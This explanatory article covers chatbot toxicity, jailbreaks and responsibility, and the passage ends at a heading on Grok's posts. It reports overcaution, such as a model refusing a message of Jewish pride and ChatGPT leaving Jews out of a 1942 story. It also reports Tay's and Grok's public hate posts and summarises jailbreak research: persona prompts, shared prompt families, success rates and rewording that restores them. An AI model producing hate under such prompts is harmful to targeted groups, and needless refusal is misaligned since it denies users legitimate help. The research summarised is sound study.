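# Toxic, pornographic and malicious output from chatbots, and who is responsible when no person reviews it

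## How a chatbot produces an answer and where a person could check it

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on a language model, which is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets the model write answers and computer code. People use chatbots for homework, office work, programming and company. Some also use them to get toxic text (hateful, threatening or abusive writing), sexual content (including sexual images of real people who never agreed to them) and malicious code (software for damaging, spying on or taking control of computers without permission).

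In older kinds of publishing, an editor could usually read an author's words before anyone else did. A chatbot's user is normally the first person to see its answer. When that answer does harm, it is often unclear who should be held responsible, partly because of how the software works.

### Text written one piece at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the slightly longer text. An answer of three hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds. If *c* stands for everything the model receives before it starts and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

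P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A chatbot builds an answer from the probabilities of successive words or word fragments, and none of those probabilities measures whether the answer is true, decent or lawful. Because the software usually picks each word or fragment with some randomness, the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one later.

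The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* compares to knobs. The largest models have 100 billion or more. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions fit the training text, which is often several terabytes, the equivalent of millions of novels. Much of that text comes from the internet. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News that a model after this training would produce "plausible internet content", a lot of it inappropriate.

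*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) measured hate speech and sexual content in 5.8 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers have used for training. Three hate-speech detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of the pages. At least one word from a list drawn from adult websites appeared on 2.36% of pages, and ten or more appeared on 0.73%. The paper also tested a common cleaning method, which scores each page by how closely its language resembles a good source such as Wikipedia. Only 0.08% of the best-scoring third of pages were heavily sexual, but hate speech remained common because well-written hate speech can pass a test of writing quality. The detector that had flagged 5.24% of the whole sample flagged 5.77% of the best-scoring third.

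Those figures describe a web snapshot from late 2020, and word lists flag some harmless text. Cleaning has probably improved since then, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, still lists publicly available internet information among the training sources, along with private datasets and text from other models. It lists automated classification as one of the cleaning steps.

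Even perfectly cleaning the training data would not rule out harmful output. A model that had learned only from chemistry textbooks might still be able to explain how to poison someone, as Science News points out. The same problem arises with code. Backup programs and extortion tools both encrypt files, so a model that is good at writing the first will be fairly good at writing the second.

### Safety training, system prompts and filters

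Providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market, therefore add further controls. One is safety training, which comes after the model's earlier training and teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers show the model sample conversations that go the way they want, ask it awkward questions, and adjust its parameters when it answers badly. This makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request, but leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. "You're not fundamentally changing the language model," Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told Science News.

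This is why people write jailbreak prompts, which are messages meant to get a model to do what it was safety-trained to refuse. A jailbreak prompt succeeds when it once again makes compliance more likely than refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests against such prompts, which OpenAI ran on the model alone, without the filters used in the live service.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. The model processes the instructions and the message as one text, so the instructions change how likely each answer is, often by a lot, but don't guarantee any particular answer. Anthropic tested this by giving Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy, counting an answer as harmless if it did not help with the harm. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of answers were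 harmless. With the prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its own chat site, 99.53% were. The prompt also raised refusals of acceptable requests from 0% to 0.34%. These are a provider's tests of its own product, though the grading was strict. Many of the answers that Anthropic counted as failures discouraged drug use but then gave too much practical detail.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check requests or outputs and block or flag some of them. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company's automated tools examine what users type and upload and what the model writes back, and typically respond to a problem with a warning or a block. A filter often gives each text a score, and the company chooses the score at which the filter acts. The International AI Safety Report (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua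 Bengio chairs, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking safeguards across training, release and later monitoring. Developers do this because they expect each safeguard to fail some of the time.

### Errors in both directions

A filter can let harm through or block something innocent. Someone at the company chooses its threshold, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement from June, says that the company had set Fable 5's filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that nearly all of one testing firm's biology and cybersecurity questions were refused, as were about 35% of the tasks in another test. These figures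 are compatible because the subjects the filters covered come up far more often in professional tests than in ordinary chats. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by early August.

Safety training involves a similar trade-off, but without a setting to adjust. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that stronger suppression of unsafe answers often comes from teaching the model a broader rule for refusing, which also blocks harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model, refused to respond to a message expressing the writer's pride in being Jewish. Most tests of this problem score each request by itself, so *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes testing groups of paraphrases to see whether rewording a request without changing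 its meaning turns an answer into a refusal.

A provider may not have to choose between a model that produces harmful output and one that refuses harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which also records the Llama example, tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The results for four models on one of its four sets of test prompts were as follows.

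| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both counts and Airavata did badly. These models are small and well behind the leading chatbots of 2026, and the graders were language models that disagreed a good deal about what counted as harmful. Still, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. Successive models from one company can look more like a trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

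The chance of at least one failure also grows with repeated attempts. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows an automated attacker several attempts and credits the model only if all of them fail. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of getting harmful help, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt and a hundred attempts, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can suspend an account long before the hundredth, but a persistent user still has a much better chance of getting harmful help than the rate for a single request suggests.

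### One request, from the user to the complaint

Suppose a user names a colleague and asks a chatbot for a message that humiliates them. The software puts the system prompt in front of the request, and a filter may check the request. The model then either refuses or starts writing, token by token. A filter may also check the output. If nothing stops the text, it appears on the user's screen within seconds, and the user can copy, send or post it. Other automated systems may review the conversation afterwards. If the colleague finds out, they may complain to the company that runs the chatbot or to the service where the message appeared.

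Human review means that a person reads or views an output. It could happen before release, after an automatic flag, or after a complaint.

Release here means sending the answer to the user, not making the model available to the public. People do read a good deal of test output before a model goes on sale. Anthropic had policy experts read transcripts of test conversations with Fable 5.1, and they noticed, among other things, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Such review can lead to changes in the model, but it cannot catch the message about the colleague, because that message had not been written yet.

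Providers describe review after a flag more fully than any other kind. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in light of the surrounding exchange and patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer study or ban the user, and the company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a narrower role for staff when businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Employees may look at flagged material in some cases where automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain.

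Complaints allow people outside the company to flag output for review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and outside notices alongside automated detection, and adds that staff "may review flagged content". In a private chat, however, only the person who asked for the output has seen it, so no one else, including the colleague, can complain until the message is passed on.

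In ordinary use, no person reviews a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. OpenAI says that automated tools screen the model's output before it reaches the user, and that people review outputs after they are flagged or reported. Having a person read every answer first would make replies too slow for conversation, and no staff could keep up with the volume. But the automated tools are responsible for both blocking harmful outputs and sending them to reviewers, so an output they fail to recognise as harmful can escape both protections.

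People can review a chatbot's output before release where someone has built in that step. A customer-service worker can edit a chatbot's draft before sending it, and a programmer can read generated code before running it. Grok publishes its answers on the social network X as it generates them. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* explains that both the requests and the replies there are public. The first person to look at an image may therefore be a stranger or the person in it.

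### Who controls what

Five parties can figure in such a case.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| User: the person who makes the request | The wording, whether to try again after a refusal, and what to do with the answer |
| Provider: the company that develops the model or chatbot and puts it on the market | Training data, safety training, the provider's own filters, and when its staff look at conversations |
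| Deployer: a business or person that uses a provider's AI system in its own service or work | Its own system prompt and filters, who may use the service, and whether an employee reads answers first |
| Platform: a service, such as X, on which users see what others post | How far a post spreads, how quickly it comes down, and who keeps an account |
| Victim: the person whom the output harms | Almost nothing beforehand; afterwards, whether to complain, go to the police or sue |

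One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is a provider, and on claude.ai it also runs the service and writes the system prompt. A business that connects its own product to the same model is a deployer and writes its own instructions. The gap between one failure in 19 and one in 213 suggests how much those instructions can matter. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, so the group's managers can decide what Grok will draw, whether the picture appears in public and how soon it comes down. An open-weight model instead spreads control among the people who download it. They can run it with no system prompt and no filter, and the provider has no conversations to monitor and no accounts to close.

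### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about these cases often go wrong because "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose the user posts the message about the colleague to a workplace group.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it. The user's request, the model, the provider's decision to offer the model and the posting of its output were all causes. Many things can be responsible in this sense, including a storm or a piece of software.

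A person is normally to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. The user easily meets both conditions. Nobody at the provider saw the message, so it is hard to blame anyone there for that specific message, but it may be quite easy to blame someone for loosening a filter after warnings.

Legal liability is the consequence the law attaches to an event, such as damages, a fine or a prison sentence. A manufacturer can have to pay for a defective product even if it took care and is not to blame. Someone can also be to blame without being liable, if no statute or precedent covers what happened.

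Someone also has to find out what went wrong, tell the people affected, take the material down and fix the system. This duty to explain and repair tends to fall on whoever holds the records and can delete the post, whether or not they did anything wrong.

The four can fall on four different parties, and a company may accept one while denying another, for instance by removing a post and apologising while contesting a lawsuit over it. In January 2026 Axios described it as unsettled who, "if anyone", is liable for harm from a chatbot's outputs. Blame can also be unclear when no person approved the message. It may rest with the people who made related decisions, such as where to set the filter's threshold or how quickly to answer a complaint. Or there may be some harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

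## Toxic text in tests and in prompts that users share

Researchers began measuring toxic text from language models before most people had used a chatbot. The models of 2020 had no safety training, and they continued whatever text they received rather than holding a conversation. One worry was that an autocomplete tool would finish an ordinary sentence with abuse.

### Harmless openings and toxic continuations

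In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produced toxic text. They took sentences from English web pages linked on Reddit and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that some news sites used to moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

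Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers instead drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, cut all 100,000 in half, and used the first halves as prompts. About 22,000 of these prompts scored 0.5 or more on their own, and the researchers labeled them toxic. The other 77,000 or so appeared harmless based on their Perspective scores.

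Five models then wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt. The researchers calculated "expected maximum toxicity" by taking the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averaging those maximums across prompts. They also counted how many prompts led to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. With OpenAI's GPT-3, 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones did. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.52 for harmless ones. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of harmless prompts produced toxic text at least once.

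That does not mean half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. Suppose 97% of a model's continuations of one harmless opening have a toxicity score of 0.1 and the other 3% score 0.8. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in *n* tries is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, and the expected maximum score is 0.1 × 0.97ⁿ + 0.8 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ).

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Expected maximum toxicity |
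|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.12 |
| 25 | 53% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.77 |

The model is the same in every row. The risk varied a lot between harmless prompts, but if it had been equal, GPT-3 would have needed only a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation to reach its 50%. Some prompts led every model to produce extremely toxic text, including a few that looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase.

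Whether a small risk per answer is acceptable depends on how many answers a service gives. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, warned that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for an application. At a million suggestions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 toxic ones.

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, less toxic. It had written toxic text at least once for 48% of the harmless prompts. Banning a list of offensive words reduced this only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Steering the model away from toxicity as it wrote brought the figure down to 17%, but this method was so slow that the researchers ran it only ten times per prompt, which gave toxic text fewer chances to appear.

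Further training of chatbots reduced toxic output by a larger proportion after harmless prompts than after toxic ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared small open-weight models with versions that their developers had further trained to follow instructions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity rate fell from 20.3% to 2.6% after harmless prompts, but only from 98.8% to 62.8% after toxic ones. The paper calls these percentages average toxicity scores, but they cannot be, because 98.8% is higher than the model's average maximum score of 0.84. They are probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text.

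### ChatGPT with an assigned persona

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, produced much less toxic text by default. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested whether this changed when the system prompt told the model to speak as someone else. In March 2023 they assigned it 90 personas, including politicians, journalists, athletes, dictators, ordinary names and simple descriptions such as "a bad person". They collected about 324,000 statements about countries, religions, races, professions and other subjects, plus 180,000 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

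The table shows results for the statements. Each toxicity figure is the average of the highest scores from sets of five tries, and the last column gives the chance that ChatGPT answered a request meant to draw out toxic text rather than refusing it.

| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
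| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The worst personas made the output almost six times as toxic. Whichever persona was speaking, some groups received more toxicity than others, and certain races received about three times as much as others. Most of the requests asked for something negative about the subject, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But ChatGPT usually refused the same requests when it had no persona, and one line in the system prompt was enough to change that.

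Deshpande and colleagues worried that a deployer could build a product on ChatGPT that abused people who didn't know a persona was in place. The deployer would bear considerable responsibility, even if none of its staff read the abuse. The provider would have decided how much a persona could override.

Personas still weakened refusals in later models, though by very different amounts. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that dictator personas clearly raised toxicity in Qwen and DeepSeek but made little difference to Tencent's Hunyuan. In *PersonaHate* (2026), three models refused nearly all of 3,400 direct requests for hateful text. With personas, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The test detected refusals by looking for stock phrases,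 so some of the answers not counted as refusals may have been harmless. All three models were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared.

### How jailbreak prompts spread

Early users of ChatGPT often had to try repeatedly to get offensive text from it. In *It Was Smart for an AI* (2023), Eve Gaumond and Benjamin Wittes describe testing whether it would write sexist verse. It refused or wrote an anthem for women's empowerment instead until Gaumond's seventh prompt, when it wrote that the woman in the song could not keep up with the men. By the next morning, Gaumond could no longer get even that. She and Wittes suspected that OpenAI had changed something, but random variation between answers might also explain it.

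Once someone shares a jailbreak prompt that works, others can reuse it instead of writing their own. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat groups, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had either labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts or posted them in places meant for jailbreaking.

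At least 803 accounts shared these jailbreak prompts, and 79% of those accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept producing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord account refined and shared 36 of them over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out.

The researchers compared the wording of the prompts and found 131 families of near-copies. Most families had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones spread across an average of seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. A new family usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. From September 2023, websites that collected prompts supplied about three-quarters of the new prompts.

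This is good evidence that people copied, improved and passed on each other's work. It is weaker evidence about trolls in particular, because the data record accounts and texts but do not show motives. Some people doubtless wanted racist abuse, while others wanted erotic fiction or just enjoyed beating the safeguards. However, a troll could paste a jailbreak prompt without knowing how it worked.

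Shen and colleagues tested how often the prompts worked by combining 55 of them, five from each of the larger families, with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricts. They asked each question five times. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or talking around it. These are the success rates for questions about hate speech.

| Model | Asked directly | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
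|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT | 13.3% | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 | 24.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Google's PaLM 2 | 22.7% | 39.7% | 86.7% |
| Vicuna, a small open-weight model | 33.3% | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Dolly, a small open-weight model | 89.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |

Dolly hardly needed a jailbreak prompt. For the other models, the gap between the last two columns matters more than the average, because users discuss which prompts work and can pick one of those.

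A successful jailbreak did not always produce toxic language. More than 22% of answers to one family of prompts, which demanded profanity, scored as toxic, compared with only 0.01% for the oldest and most widely shared family. The model had often answered forbidden questions politely, and a toxicity score would not detect those answers.

OpenAI's defences improved sharply that November. Across all 13 subjects, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the March 2023 version and 67.1% for the June version, but 10.3% for the version of 6 November. The best prompt from the larger families fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. The new version even refused to answer a simple sum when it came with a familiar jailbreak prompt, so OpenAI had probably taught the system to recognise the prompts. That would also explain why small changes in wording restored much of their effect. In one test, such changes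 raised the best prompt's success rate to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without changes.

Separate filters helped only a little. OpenAI's own moderation filter cut the average success rate on the March version by nine percentage points, and two filters from other companies cut it by three and two points.

Shared prompts make blame harder to assign. The person who wrote a jailbreak prompt may be partly responsible for abuse that a stranger produces with it months later, though neither the writer nor the provider will have seen that abuse. But the provider can often see the prompt. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. By the time they submitted the paper, only one developer, the group behind Vicuna,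 had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was looking into the problem. After a warning like this, a company will find it harder to say that it could not have known what its model might produce.

### What an automatic toxicity score can get wrong

Studies of toxicity depend heavily on software to judge outputs, because no research team could read half a million of them. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that Perspective was never fit for such a central role.

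Part of the problem is that Perspective scores a short text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. It gives a joke threat between friends playing a game the same score as identical words sent to a former partner. Perspective is also bad at detecting hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognize, and it tends to label replies that oppose hate speech as hateful.

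Perspective's errors fall unevenly on different groups. In an early test by Jigsaw itself, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. Later research found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, while missing hatred against marginalised groups. The same insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training comments or exactly how, so outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their cause.

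Gehman and colleagues knew about several of these biases in 2020 and compared Perspective's judgements with their own. The two agreed on 88% of 100 sampled web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. Gehman's team treated a score as the probability that a text was toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real settings. If they are right, a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such comments in ordinary use would be toxic.

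Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without clearly marking the versions. When another team rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. Someone who compared one model's published score from 2020 with another's from 2023 could easily have mistaken the effect of a Perspective update for better training.

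Some developers had also used Perspective to remove toxic pages from their training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. A model that had seen less African-American English because Perspective rated it as toxic could therefore get a better score from the same tool. These problems will not end when Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the most widely used open alternative was trained on Jigsaw's data, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name.

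### What has improved by 2026

Despite these doubts about the scores, current models write less toxic text than the models of 2020, at least without provocation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts through two models, 100 times each, and judged the outputs with a different classifier. Most prompts were unlikely to produce toxic text, though some did.

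OpenAI's models have improved even more at resisting old jailbreak prompts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test covering 34 identity groups. They gave each model 1,836 requests, some direct and some inside one of two known jailbreak prompts. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts in the original test and none in the repeat. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, also produced none.

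Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, produced 1,253 texts that the grader called hateful. Only 918 of the requests it received asked for something negative, so it must also have produced such text in reply to neutral or positive requests. GPT-OSS's result shows that an open-weight model can come with strong refusals. But anyone who has downloaded an older model such as Mistral's can keep using it, because the company cannot withdraw those copies.

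The grader, GPT-5-mini, was another language model. It agreed with human readers on 87.6% of a sample of 900 texts, and when they disagreed, it more often called a harmless text hateful than a hateful text harmless. On the original test's texts, it was least accurate for those about Asian, Black and non-binary people, so replacing Perspective with a language model had not removed the uneven errors. The zeros for the two newer OpenAI models are more reliable, since the grader and the human readers agreed on all the sampled texts from those models. They show that two jailbreak prompts from the earlier test had stopped working on those models, but not how well the models would resist a new one.

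Developers therefore keep having to replace their tests. OpenAI introduced harder ones, drawn from difficult real conversations, because its models were nearing full marks on the older set. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, did at least as well on these harder tests as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category, while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap may overstate the progress, because OpenAI built its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. Also, in the tests that the system card describes, half the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied training data for Astra, and the other half came from one that had not.

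Anthropic's progress has not been steady. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to a high share of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. In September, it found that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, the model performed about the same as its predecessor.

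Outside researchers have also found weaknesses that single requests can miss. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Guarino (2025), in *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*, that repeated requests to make an earlier statement more toxic could easily lead some models to produce antisemitic text, including Holocaust denial and calls for ethnic cleansing. Guarino also reported that a test by the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, found bias against Jews and Israel in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Meta objected that the test made models choose from fixed answers, which users rarely ask them to do. That objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to KhudaBukhsh's finding or to what users drew out of live systems, such as the antisemitic replies that Grok posted on X in July 2025.

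Image generators are much worse than language models at refusing hateful requests. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested whether current systems would make hateful pictures using human-like animals and similar characters. Of 14,250 requests, 88.3% resulted in a hateful image. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was the most likely to produce no picture, but it still produced one for 67% to 82% of requests, depending on the task, and more than 90% of those pictures were hateful. A company can evidently get its language model to refuse hateful text and still have an image model that produces the equivalent picture.

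### What needless refusals cost

A provider could reduce toxic text further by making its models refuse more, but this would often hurt the people the refusals were meant to protect. A filter that treats the word "gay" or African-American English as a warning sign will block gay and Black users more often when they talk about their own lives. Filtering the training data the same way can also make a model worse at understanding them. The small Llama model that refused a message of Jewish pride made much the same mistake.

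Refusals also hinder people who fight hate speech. A moderator may need a chatbot to explain a slur, and researchers need examples of abuse to train the software that detects it. *PersonaHate* used personas to generate such examples. It argues that because models refuse many direct requests, a training set built from their answers may contain too much abuse against the groups that safeguards protect least. A detector trained on that set would be likely to miss abuse against other groups.

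Filters disrupt users less when another model can answer the questions they block. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged a science question as risky, for example, the service passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, at least one group of testers found that the switch could happen in the middle of a task and that the response itself did not mention it, so a user might not know which model had done the work.

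Avoiding a sensitive subject can also make an answer false. After the attempts at sexist verse, Gaumond asked ChatGPT to continue a story about a man driving trains in Germany in February 1942. When Gaumond asked who the passengers were, ChatGPT suggested soldiers, evacuees and workers. Gaumond asked twice more, the second time mentioning a crying woman who was saying the name Moshe, but ChatGPT never mentioned Jews. Gaumond and Wittes remarked that a Holocaust denier could have been proud of the result, and thought OpenAI's safeguards against antisemitic text had caused the omission.

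## Hate posted in public by Tay in 2016 and by Grok in July 2025

When a chatbot has its own social media account, an audience sees the hateful text that trolls get it to write, and the company has very little time to react. This happened with Microsoft's Tay on Twitter in 2016 and with xAI's Grok in 2025 on X, the name Elon Musk gave Twitter after buying it.

### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. It designed Tay to sound like a young American woman and to pick up people's habits of speech by exchanging messages with them. In less than 24 hours, users got Tay to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter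 Rants*.

Some of Tay's abuse was simple repetition. *Learning from Tay* (Loukides, 2016) relayed a Guardian report that users had encouraged Tay to repeat Nazi slogans, and MIT Technology Review attributed part of the trouble to Tay repeating users' comments. A repeated slogan is hardly evidence of learning. The user chose the words, and Microsoft's mistake was to let strangers publish them through its account.

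Other messages are harder to explain this way. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting people and ended up generating racial and political abuse of its own. A writer for MIT Technology Review joined an exchange about an encyclopedia entry and got back an offensive remark about the singer Taylor Swift that nobody had asked for. Even that remark does not prove that trolls had taught Tay to write such things, because Tay had also learned from material that Microsoft gave it before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay as drawing associations from both sources without understanding the words, and warns that there are limits to what anyone can reconstruct afterwards.

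Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March and accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability but did not explain what it was, as the BBC's Dave Lee (2016) pointed out in *Tay*. The admission was fairly narrow, because Microsoft took the blame for failing to predict one attack but not for releasing a chatbot that learned from strangers.

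Peter Lee also wrote that the team had built a lot of filtering and had tested Tay under many conditions. MIT Technology Review quoted the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who thought Tay should have had filters from the start to make it decline to discuss words such as "genocide". If Lee was right, the filters either did not cover such obvious words or were easy to get around. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test five days after the apology. Tay posted messages about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

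### Changes to Grok before 8 July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two earlier problems that year caused by changes to Grok's system prompt. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI. In May, Grok answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", started publishing the system prompt, and promised to prevent employees from changing it without review.

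In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says this was true, but Musk called it false and promised a change.

The table lists the main events of the following month in US Eastern time. The faulty update's end time is based on xAI's statement that it was live for 16 hours.

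| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI adds new lines to the published system prompt |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 2 am | An update to the code around the model goes live |
| Tuesday, during the day | Grok posts antisemitic abuse, praise for Hitler and violent sexual text about Will Stancil |
| Tuesday, about 6 pm | The update's 16 hours end, and Grok's account calls the earlier posts an "unacceptable error" |
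| Tuesday, about 7 pm | The account announces that xAI is removing posts and has acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it |
| Tuesday night | xAI deletes one of Sunday's new lines |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk blames Grok's compliance with users |
| Friday 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and blames the code update |

The line xAI deleted had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* noted that xAI could also have made unpublished changes.

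### The posts of 8 July

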